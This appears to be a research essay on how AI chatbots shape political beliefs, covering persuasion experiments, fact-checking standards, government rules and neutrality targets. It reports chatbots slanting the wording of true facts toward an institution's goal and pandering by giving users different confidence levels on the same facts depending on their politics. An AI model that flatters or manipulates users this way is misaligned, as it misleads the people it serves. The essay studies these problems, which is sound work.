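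If falsehoods are mostly a by-product, an honest chatbot should be able to correct people almost as well without them. This is consistent with *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues found that a model told only to inform people lowered conspiracy beliefs as much as one told to persuade them. But a dishonest developer's chatbot would also be almost as persuasive without falsehoods, as long as enough true facts supported the wrong conclusion.

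### How models slant true facts

Checking whether facts were selected to favour one side is harder than checking whether each statement is true, because someone has to decide what belongs in a fair summary. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, avoided much of this difficulty by inventing the evidence. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario contained three facts in favour and three against, all of which the researchers stipulated were true.

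Twelve model configurations summarised the same facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in the role of an employee whose institution wanted a particular outcome. The researchers measured selection as the share of favourable facts that a summary included minus the share of unfavourable ones, then compared the two summaries.

The institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The largest change in the selection score was 0.03, equivalent to leaving out one more unfavourable fact in about one summary in ten. The goal affected wording more. An AI judge scored each mention of a fact as 1 if the wording favoured the institution's goal, −1 if it worked against the goal and 0 if it was neutral. The average rose by 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model. For example, a summary might call a maximum loss "just $8,900", which keeps the number but makes it sound small. Favourable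 facts also tended to come earlier.

Giannouris and colleagues' results don't show that models rarely omit inconvenient facts. A summary has room for all six facts, while a conversation about immigration or vaccines has room for only a tiny fraction of the relevant evidence. They also didn't tell the models to be as persuasive as possible, whereas the political experiments did. Their selection score compares coverage of the two sides, which works when each side has three facts. In the bail example, a summary that named three counties on each side would include all the rises but fewer than half of the falls.

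### When is a fall in belief an improvement?

Lowering a participant's belief in a theory misleads them if the theory is true, so Costello and colleagues had an AI system with web search rate whether the theories were true. It classified 91 percent as false and 2 percent as true, with the rest in between.

Debunking theories like these will therefore usually make people more accurate. But the same proportions make it hard to tell a chatbot that follows the evidence from one that argues against everything. Suppose 100 people hold theories in these proportions, and belief in the seven unclear ones does not change. A chatbot that lowers belief in the other 93 by 12 points raises average accuracy by 10.7 points. One that lowers belief in the false theories by 12 points and raises belief in the true ones by 12 raises average accuracy by 11.2. The first study's estimate of the debunking effect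 was uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the experiment could not have detected this 0.5-point difference.

Accuracy is harder to judge when the truth is unclear. One of the topics people named was the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, on which US intelligence agencies have disagreed. If someone's confidence in it drops from 50 to 20 percent, no one can tell whether she became more accurate without first judging how strong the evidence is.

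Calibration is a better test. A person is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims she holds with 70 percent confidence are true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Researchers could choose 100 claims about alleged conspiracies, half of them true, without telling the chatbot which ones are true. They would then compare people's confidence in the claims with the correct answers, both before and after the conversations.

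| | Confidence | Share of those claims that are true | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 60 for all 100 claims | 50% | 0.26 |
| After a chatbot that debunks everything | 30 for all 100 claims | 50% | 0.29 |
| After a chatbot that says "nobody knows" | 50 for all 100 claims | 50% | 0.25 |
| After a chatbot that follows the evidence | 80 for 50 claims, 20 for the other 50 | 80% and 20% | 0.16 |

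The chatbot that debunks everything makes calibration worse here, though it would do well in an ordinary debunking experiment. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because the chatbot that says "nobody knows" leaves people perfectly calibrated but unable to tell true claims from false ones. The score in the last column reflects both calibration and the ability to tell true from false. It is the average squared distance between confidence, expressed as a fraction, and 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

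Researchers have run similar experiments, mostly on less political questions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy was 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

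Confidence can rise even when accuracy doesn't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had GPT-4.5 discuss science and logic questions with students. On the last question of the first experiment, the model always argued against the student's answer and was right about half the time. Students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers went from 51 to 47 percent, no better than guessing.

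People learned to discount an unreliable assistant if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across the experiments with this feedback, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21 percent. Without feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent. People rarely get prompt feedback on political claims, so Jones and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that users will notice when a chatbot misleads them.

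Even a chatbot that is always right may not make people better at judging claims on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to classify news items as real or fake over a month. The chatbot tried to change people's minds when they were wrong and supported them when they were right. Before the study, the researchers removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot had misclassified. People's accuracy was 21 percent higher while they had the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3 percent. The study was small, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but it suggests that people can become more accurate about the claims they discuss with a chatbot and still get worse at judging new ones without it.

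### Which requirements do the experiments check?

| Study | Each statement is true | The selection is representative | The listener ends up closer to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (conspiracy theories, both directions) | Yes | No | Inferred, because nearly all the theories were false |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | No | No, since the outcome was political opinion |
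| Giannouris and colleagues | True facts supplied | Partly | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Only the answer it argued for | No | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | Only the answer it argued for | No | Yes |
| Rani and colleagues | Only its verdict on each item | No | Yes |

The political experiments mostly check whether statements are accurate, and the experiments that check what listeners believe mostly use quiz questions or news items. Representative selection has been studied least, although someone who wants to mislead people with true facts would do it by choosing unrepresentative ones. Researchers could test all three requirements together by giving a chatbot a fixed body of evidence with a known answer, like the figures from the ten counties, and measuring what it says, what it leaves out and what its listeners end up believing.

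## Who decides what counts as accurate?

In the bail example, the right answer followed from the figures for ten counties and a stated rule for weighing them. A developer who wants a chatbot to make people more accurate about real politics has no such table, so the right answers have to come from someone. Critics can therefore object as follows:

1. To score a chatbot on accuracy, the developer needs a reference standard.
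2. Some person or organisation chooses that standard.
3. That party can make mistakes, or can fall under the control of people who want a particular answer, which political scientists call capture.
4. A chatbot trained on the score moves users toward whatever the standard supports, right or wrong.
5. So an accuracy-anchored target gives that party power over what users believe.

This is the relocation argument. It holds that an accuracy target moves the power to shape opinion without removing it.

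The first premise has exceptions, because a developer can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot tells one user it is 95 percent confident of a claim and tells another it is 85 percent confident, though neither has given it new evidence, at least one of those numbers is off by five points or more, whatever level of confidence the evidence supports. But comparing answers this way won't catch an error the chatbot makes consistently.

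The second premise is true, but the party can be a large and divided group. No single person decides what a Wikipedia article contains, and a prediction market's price reflects the bets of everyone who trades in it. Such groups are harder to capture, although someone still writes the site's rules.

It is hard to deny that any standard of accuracy will make errors. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should build AI that doesn't lie, yet accepts that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors". A standard should therefore be judged by how often it errs, in which direction, and whether anyone would notice.

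The experiments by Costello and colleagues support the fourth premise, since a model that was free to invent evidence could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could debunk them. An assistant with a false standard of accuracy could therefore change people's beliefs about as well as one with a true standard. Even a small effect would matter, because a popular assistant would repeat it in millions of conversations.

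The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a worse target than the alternatives. That depends on how good the available standards of accuracy are and on who would set the other targets.

### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are journalists who pick a public statement, compare it with records and expert opinion, and publish a verdict, usually on a scale with ratings such as "mostly true" and "half true". A developer could use thousands of these verdicts as a reference standard.

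Fact-checkers mostly agree with each other. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* compares FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker on 150 claims from advertisements in 2008 and 2012. Every combination of them agreed on at least 95 percent of the claims they had all checked.

For *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), researchers at Penn State collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both sites had checked. The sites rated 228 of these claims differently, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers adjusted for systematic differences in how the sites rate claims. According to Poynter (2023), the sites disagreed about the meaning of "anyone" in a claim that the Republican candidate Ben Carson wanted to deport "anyone" involved in voter fraud and revoke their citizenship.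 Snopes took the word to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim mostly false.

Small differences in rating matter more to a developer than to a newspaper reader, because the developer has to turn each verdict into a number. If "false" becomes 5 percent and "mostly false" becomes 25 percent, two fact-checkers who give the same statement those two ratings broadly agree, but they set different targets for a chatbot. Fact-checkers agree less about ambiguous statements than about obvious truths and falsehoods, and they rarely choose the same statements to check.

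Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Suppose two fact-checkers sort claims into true and false, each is right 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 98 percent of claims (0.99² + 0.01²). Agreement that high would be strong evidence of accuracy if their mistakes were known to be independent. But two fact-checkers who read the same newspapers and consult the same experts could agree on everything and share every mistake.

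Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to fact-checking itself. They complain that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and that they rate predictions. For example, a senator might say that crime rose because the city cut its police budget, and that it will rise again next year. A single verdict of "half true" doesn't tell readers whether she is wrong about the rise, its cause or the prediction. Uscinski and Butler think these habits rest on a "naïve political epistemology", which assumes that facts are never open to interpretation, so a politician who disagrees with the fact-checkers must be lying.

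Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler were guilty of the biased selection they complained about, because they had drawn on organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also pointed to the agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that this agreement could just as easily come from shared political bias, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about causes.

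Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers can't by itself rule out shared bias. But shared bias is less likely to explain agreement about how a senator voted, which any reader can look up, than agreement about why crime rose. Fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore a good reference standard for matters of record but a doubtful one for claims about causes. Evans and colleagues suggest evaluating each claim in a statement separately, which would partly address his objection. A developer could also look for agreement between fact-checkers with opposing politics, since they are less likely to share a bias.

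### Experts and crowds

Fact-checkers often rely on experts, so a developer might survey experts directly. But the share of experts who accept a claim may differ from the level of confidence the evidence supports. If 60 percent of economists accept a claim, the evidence may support more than 60 percent confidence in it, because the majority may have much better evidence than the minority.

Evans and colleagues suggest that a truthful chatbot could answer a disputed question, such as what effects the minimum wage has, by reporting surveys of economists or summarising the main arguments. This replaces a disputed claim with a claim about what economists answered, which anybody can check. But someone who wants to know whether she will lose her job if the minimum wage rises still has to decide how far to trust the economists.

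Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, thought a bacterium caused many of them. A chatbot trained at the time to match medical opinion would have talked people out of a correct theory. Doctors changed their minds over the next decade or so as trials showed that antibiotics cured patients. A standard based on expert opinion therefore has to change as expert opinion does, and preferably leave room for minority views that may turn out to be correct.

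Ordinary people can also act as raters. If each of 25 raters independently has a 60 percent chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 15 percent of the time. Pooling ratings can therefore make judgments less accurate when a misconception is common. Choosing raters from both parties keeps one party's mistakes from deciding the result, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both parties make.

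Raters can also judge something other than accuracy. Researchers at Stanford asked people to rate the political slant of AI models' answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the instructions led many models to take a more neutral stance that more users trusted. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, thinks companies could adjust their models using such ratings. But the ratings don't measure accuracy, since a correct answer about who won the 2020 election will seem slanted to someone who thinks the other candidate won.

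### Developers and their models

In practice, the developer decides first, because it writes the model's instructions and chooses which of these other standards to use. A developer might tell its model to state established facts plainly and to present both sides of contested questions. This rule still leaves the developer to decide which questions are contested. If it treats the safety of vaccines as contested, the model will present a false balance, and if it treats the effects of the minimum wage as settled, the model will take a side in an ongoing dispute among economists.

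*AI's Political Architecture* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both released studies within a few weeks "purporting to show" that their models have no ideological bias. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so outsiders need enough detail to repeat the test. The article also says that Elon Musk promised to make xAI's chatbot Grok "politically neutral" but pushed through hasty changes, after which Grok embraced the name "MechaHitler". One owner can evidently change a chatbot's standard quickly and badly. Developers may also have reasons other than accuracy to change it, since Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes AI companies as increasingly entangled in partisan politics.

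A developer can also have a model judge whether claims are accurate. Researchers did this in several of the experiments above because there were hundreds of thousands of claims, too many for people to check. But a model trained on the same texts as the chatbot it checks may make the same mistakes. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, which is why the chatbot in the Kirk experiment denied that he had been murdered.

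Even a judge that recognised every false statement would miss some of AI's influence on opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI-written summaries of history shifted readers' opinions. Chatbots can produce such summaries even when the question is neutral and the facts are right. The effect was small, and AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes it as the difference between leaning toward a moderate stance and leaning toward a somewhat liberal one. Preventing it would require judging an answer's framing as well as its facts, which would give the judge more discretion.

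### One fact, several levels of confidence

Some chatbots seem to apply different standards of accuracy to different users. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok give people with different politics different accounts of the same facts. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five kinds of user, from an extreme conservative to an extreme liberal, in three tones of voice. Each simulated user tried to win the chatbot over in arguments about immigration, elections and vaccines, without stating an ideology. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

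In the tests reported in *AI Pandering*, chatbots were asked at the end of each conversation how confident people can be, from 0 to 100, that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. The wording never changed, but the chatbots' confidence varied with the user's apparent politics. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users. The paper reports that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

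The answers to open-ended questions varied less. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly answered no in about 60 to 70 percent of conversations with extreme conservatives and in more than 85 percent of those with centrists and liberals. Grok's figures were about 65 percent for extreme conservatives and 75 percent for liberals. But ChatGPT nearly always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking, and its explanation of global warming didn't clearly vary with the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt when a question leaves room for hedging.

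A hedged answer can be as accurate as a direct one. "There is no credible evidence of widespread fraud" is true, and it may be more careful than a flat "no". The varying confidence ratings are harder to defend, because the evidence about the 2020 elections doesn't depend on who is asking. The size of the effect is uncertain. The simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit. The paper is also a preprint, and the version of ChatGPT they tested, GPT-4o, is no longer a leading model.

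MIT researchers who studied chatbots' answers about an election found that models can be "sensitive to steering" (Fortune, 2025). Cen, one of the researchers, thinks it could be better for a chatbot to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

Pandering matters for the relocation argument because it shows that when nobody enforces a standard of accuracy, the user's existing opinion can become the standard. A conservative who wrongly suspects that many noncitizens voted then gets a weaker correction than a liberal who never believed it, even though deferring to users' opinions may sound respectful of their independence.

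### Do chatbots pull people toward experts or toward the middle?

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch was more hopeful in March 2026. UnHerd (2026) quotes him as saying that chatbots will "nudge people away from the most extreme positions" and toward moderate views that fit expert opinion. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that he used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and that all the major models showed this moderating tendency.

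In UnHerd, the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticises how Burn-Murdoch reached this result. Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the users, told half of them what to believe on the basis of survey data, and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then estimated each user's new opinion by giving 80 percent of the weight to the original position *x* and 20 percent to the chatbot's response *r*:

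new position = 0.8*x* + 0.2*r*

Rosen-Birch calls the weight arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch had justified it with a persuasion study published in *Science*. But that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, so it doesn't imply that users in general move a fifth of the way toward whatever a chatbot tells them.

The formula also produces much of the convergence by itself. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the distance between any two users shrinks by exactly a fifth, even if the answer is false. If the chatbot panders completely, so that *r* equals *x* for every user, the distance doesn't shrink at all. The simulation can therefore show where the chatbots stand and how much their answers vary, but not how far real people would move. Brady and Finkel also reject the hopeful interpretation in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

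Moderate opinion and expert opinion are also different standards. Climate scientists' view of what causes global warming lies near one end of the range of public opinion. Ruth, who shared that view, would become less accurate if a chatbot moved her toward the middle. An average over many topics can hide this difference.

### The US government's rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the large language models that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The order has two principles:

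- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully. They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

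Few developers would object to the wording of the first principle, but the guidance doesn't name a reference standard for truth or explain how to settle a dispute between an agency and a company about whether an answer is accurate. It mostly requires paperwork. Companies must supply their acceptable use rules, a summary of the model's training and risks, help for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the company's own test results for political bias.

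Agencies can enforce these rules by ending a contract if a company refuses to correct a violation. Vought gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has since applied the requirements to all new solicitations and orders for such models through its own purchasing instructions.

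The rules cover only what the government buys, and they contain no list of approved facts. But their principles are vague, which leaves a lot to the official who applies them. An official who dislikes a true answer could call it an ideological dogma, and a company with a large contract would have a reason to give in. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the "ideological biases or social agendas" the order targets include "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A later president could keep the two principles and name a different dogma. None of this shows that an agency has misused the rules, but the rules do little to prevent misuse.

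Other governments go much further. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, has refused to discuss the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

### How a bad standard could last

Evans and colleagues describe how politics could corrupt an official judge of AI truthfulness. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, who make biased rulings. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that earlier judges had certified as truthful, so the bias could outlast the politicians who introduced it. An honest mistake could persist in the same way if it became a precedent.

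Several safeguards have been proposed for the bodies that would judge whether a chatbot's statements are true. Judges should rely on evidence instead of precedent, treat many of their rulings as provisional and keep re-examining them. A chatbot should be free to express almost any opinion if it adds a suitable caveat, such as that the official judges would probably consider the statement false. This would have allowed a chatbot in 1983 to argue that bacteria cause ulcers. Having several judging bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but would also increase the chance that some group controls at least one.

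The most important safeguard is a modest aim. Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that current AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Judges applying this rule could penalise a chatbot for confidently asserting that the Earth is flat, but they wouldn't need to know exactly how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. An accuracy-anchored target is more ambitious because it scores what the user ends up believing. Whoever sets it has to supply a figure for every claim, which gives them more power than a narrower standard would.

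### Every other target has an author too

The best reply to the relocation argument is that it also applies to developers who give up on accuracy. Walter wrote the scale whose midpoint his chatbot aimed for. A developer who scores warmth has to choose the questionnaire and decide which opponents it asks about. If the target is approval by both sides, someone has to decide which sides count. Lena Slachmuijlder raises this problem in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* when she asks who will separate legitimate perspectives from fringe ones. A company that rejects all these targets will still train its chatbot on something, such as user ratings.

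The other targets have the same problem, but a factual standard has an advantage over them because evidence can show that it is wrong. If a captured standard treated it as fact that violent crime had risen in a city, a journalist could check that claim against police records and a survey of victims. No such check could show that the middle of Walter's scale was the wrong place for opinion on Ukraine. Nor can any measurement show how warmly people ought to feel toward their opponents, although a thermometer rating can misreport how warmly they do feel.

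Argentina shows how such a check works and how a government can obstruct it. After officials took control of the national consumer price index in 2007, they published false inflation figures, often less than half of what independent economists estimated from other sources, including provincial government figures and shop prices. In 2011, the government began to fine firms that published higher estimates.

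The reply therefore holds only if the standard's verdicts are public and critics understand the subject, have evidence that the standard's owner doesn't control, and are free to publish it. Evans and colleagues warn that if AI systems come to understand some topics better than any human judge, the judges will have to either reject claims they can't verify or take them on trust.

### From crime figures to values

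How well the reply works also depends on the claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What could show that the standard is wrong | Does the reply work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Police recorded fewer violent crimes in the city this year | The records, which anyone can look up | Yes, if the records are honest |
| Settled science | Human activity caused most of the warming since 1950 | Measurements by independent teams | Yes, though most users have to trust specialists |
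| Disputed among experts | A much higher minimum wage would cost many jobs | New studies, which experts may interpret differently | Partly |
| Fact combined with a loaded term | Voter ID laws are voter suppression | Data on turnout, for the factual part only | Only for the factual part |
| Value | The US should admit fewer immigrants | Nothing by itself | No |

When experts disagree, a developer can still score some changes of mind without taking sides. Suppose competent experts differ on how much confidence the evidence for a claim supports, with estimates ranging from 30 to 60 percent. A user who drops from 90 to 60 has become more accurate whichever expert is right. A further drop to 30 would make the user more accurate if the right figure is 30, but less accurate if it is 60. The developer could reward the first drop and ignore the second.

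This gives the standard less power, but someone still has to decide which experts are competent and where the range ends. People with money at stake will try to influence these decisions. In the 1960s, tobacco companies would have wanted chatbots to treat the link between smoking and cancer as an open question, which would have required a very wide range. Evans and colleagues note that powerful interests and ambiguous evidence often go together, as they do for the minimum wage, but not always. On evolution and intelligent design, the pressure is strong even though the evidence is clear. If the range widened whenever people complained, the most persistent complainers would have the most influence over it.

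Loaded terms need different treatment. Researchers can estimate how much a voter ID law reduces turnout, and a chatbot can correct someone who has the figure wrong. But whether a given reduction amounts to "suppression" depends on what the word means, why legislators passed the law, and how much harm is acceptable for the sake of security. A reference standard that marks the claim "this law suppresses votes" as true or false settles all of these questions at once, a practice Uscinski and Butler criticised.

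The reply does not hold for questions of value. Facts about wages and crime bear on how many immigrants a country should admit, and an accuracy target can cover them. But people who agree on the facts can still want different policies, as in the dispute over the coal plants, and no record or experiment could show that a standard had picked the wrong policy. A developer who scored users' final positions would be choosing the policy herself, just as she would by picking the middle of a scale.

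She might also do this without noticing, because many political sentences combine facts and values. One of the opinions that Bisbee and colleagues gave their mainstream liberal was that immigrants are "a net positive to the U.S. economy and culture". Economists can study the effect on the economy, though someone still has to decide whose gains and losses to count. Whether immigrants benefit the culture depends on what a person wants that culture to be. If a reference standard marked the whole sentence as true, a chatbot could push people toward one side's values, and the change would count as a gain in accuracy.

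## What other goals could an assistant be given?

A developer who aims for moderation or warmth may weaken justified beliefs, and one who aims for accuracy gives power to whoever sets the reference standard. Several narrower goals might avoid both problems, and three of the earlier cases can help test them. Ruth and Paul disagree about global warming, and the evidence strongly supports Ruth. Two people agree on the facts about coal, but one wants to close the plants within five years and the other wants to wait 25 years. In the Dreyfus affair, one camp was right that an army officer was innocent.

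### Correcting only beliefs about opponents

An assistant could correct what people wrongly believe about the other side and leave their other beliefs alone. The developer would score it with the formula for factual correction, applied only to beliefs about opponents. The score would rise even when a user learns that her opponents are worse than she thought, so it wouldn't reward the assistant for flattering them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, ten minutes with a chatbot made such beliefs more accurate.

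Ruth would stay 97 percent confident about the warming, but might learn that most people who doubt it care about their grandchildren as much as she does. But the assistant would have no reason to tell Paul he is wrong about the climate. In the coal case, the woman who wants to close the plants quickly might learn that many people who want to wait also worry about the climate.

In the Dreyfus affair, this goal would have covered the popular story that a secret Jewish "syndicate" was paying Dreyfus's defenders. It would also have required the assistant to confirm that officers had forged evidence, even if that made Dreyfus's supporters angrier. But it would not have covered the main question of whether Dreyfus was a spy.

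The relocation argument is weaker here, because opponents are usually the best authority on what they think, and anyone can check a poll by repeating it. But the developer still chooses which beliefs to correct, and could make only the corrections that make one party look better.

### Stating the other side's case

Another goal is for users to understand a view without accepting it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an exact standard for this, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. You pass if people who hold the opposing view accept your statement of it as readily as one from their own side.

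*The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports a version of this test given to 1,200 people in the UK, 200 on each side of three disputed topics. Participants wrote reasons for and against their own position, and people on the other side rated the reasons. Many participants understood their opponents well, and those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. This is a correlation, and people who already respect their opponents may listen to them more carefully.

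In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into an exercise for 203 people, mostly students at an American university. They randomly assigned each participant to defend their own view or the opposite one on an issue such as abortion law. Participants had 25 minutes to prepare. In the first sessions, 151 of them then debated by anonymous text chat for 25 minutes. In later sessions, the other 52 wrote essays instead.

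Each debate paired two people who agreed, one of whom pretended to disagree. Other participants read the exchange and judged who was pretending and who had the better argument. A debater had to seem both sincere and persuasive to win a bonus.

The researchers measured participants' own opinions on the issue and how warmly they felt toward someone who disagreed with them. The table shows changes in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings or an opinion closer to the other side's, and an asterisk marks results statistically distinguishable from zero.

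| | Warmth, right after | Warmth, 2–6 weeks later | Opinion, right after | Opinion, 2–6 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debated for the other side | +0.26* | +0.37* | +0.61* | +0.50* |
| Difference from debating for own side | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.42* | +0.22 |
| Wrote for the other side | +0.45* | −0.15 | +0.91* | +0.73* |
| Difference from writing for own side | +0.55* | −0.15 | +0.78* | +0.78* |

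(The paper's abstract gives 0.51 instead of 0.61 for the immediate change of opinion in the debates.)

Gamba and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that debating from the other side produces lasting warmth, while writing produces only a brief improvement. Weeks later, people who had debated for the other side were warmer than at the start, but not significantly warmer than people who had defended their own view. Every group did an exercise, so the study can't show how much feelings would have changed without one. The debaters and writers also took part at different times, and there were few writers.

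The effect on opinions is clearer, and it is a problem for anyone who wants understanding without agreement. People who argued for the other side moved toward it, and much of the change lasted for weeks. In Zhu and colleagues' chatbot study, however, people's opinions moved more when they defended their own view. The results may differ because Gamba's participants spent 25 minutes building the case before anyone answered them.

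How well people argued made little detectable difference. Debaters whom the judges found sincere and persuasive did not become warmer than the others, and their opinions had moved slightly less right after the debate. This suggests that preparing the case changes people more than passing the test does. An assistant could therefore score users on whether they pass and separately check that they haven't given up a well-supported belief.

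That check would matter for Ruth. She could learn to explain why Paul distrusts climate scientists without her own beliefs becoming less accurate, but if she spent an hour writing the best case against human-caused warming, she might start to believe it. The exercise suits the coal dispute better, because each person has a reasonable case that the other could learn to state.

A supporter of Dreyfus could have learned to explain why an ordinary reader trusted a unanimous court. But for the most committed antisemites to take him for one of their own, he would have had to write a convincing antisemitic pamphlet.

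### Answers that both sides approve

An assistant could also aim for answers that people on both sides consider fair. In 2025, Stray proposed a rule for this called maximum equal approval, modelled partly on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in a way that all the main participants can accept. An answer can meet this rule even if people disagree with it or would prefer one that takes their side.

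Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the rule formally. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the approval an answer receives from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule has two steps:

1. Discard an answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
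2. Among the remaining answers, choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s₁* − *s₂*|.

Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally could win.

To test the rule, the researchers chose 20 American controversies about values, such as abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, many of them angry or loaded, and collected 1,600 answers from five AI models. Each of 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval for some of the answers.

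| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. Grok's default answer is just as even on these averages, but the first step eliminates it because both sides preferred the balanced answer. The researchers applied the rule to each issue separately, and the balanced answer won on 60 percent of the issues.

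Average approval was less than 10 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took the participant's side. The gap was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where it reached 26 percent among conservatives. Approval of the balanced answer was also moderate. When participants rated the statement "I approve of this AI response", the balanced answer fell somewhat short of "agree" (0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing).

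Stray and colleagues admit that approval is "not synonymous with truth", but they give reasons to expect their rule to favour factual answers. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which lowers approval for answers that contain them, and to answers that make their own case badly. Stray adds that if both sides value accuracy, neither will approve of an answer that leaves out important evidence. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for future work, along with the hope that such answers will lead people to true beliefs.

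The hypothesis depends on people recognising when an answer is misleading. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who heard false claims in favour of a conspiracy theory thought more highly of the chatbot than people who heard the case against the theory. People who hold a false belief may also disapprove of an accurate answer because it contradicts them.

Suppose an answer that plainly states the evidence on global warming scores 0.85 with people like Ruth and 0.35 with people like Paul. Another answer, which gives each view an equally strong paragraph, scores 0.60 and 0.65. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both pass the first step. The second answer then wins because the gap between its two scores is only 0.05, even though it gives readers a false impression of the evidence.

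Stray and colleagues chose questions of value partly to avoid this problem. They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust, and Paul's may be one of them. An answer that stated the evidence and explained why some people distrust it might win approval from both sides, but the study didn't test this. If a user believes the earth is flat, Stray suggests including the case for that view, in the hope that the case for a round earth will prove stronger.

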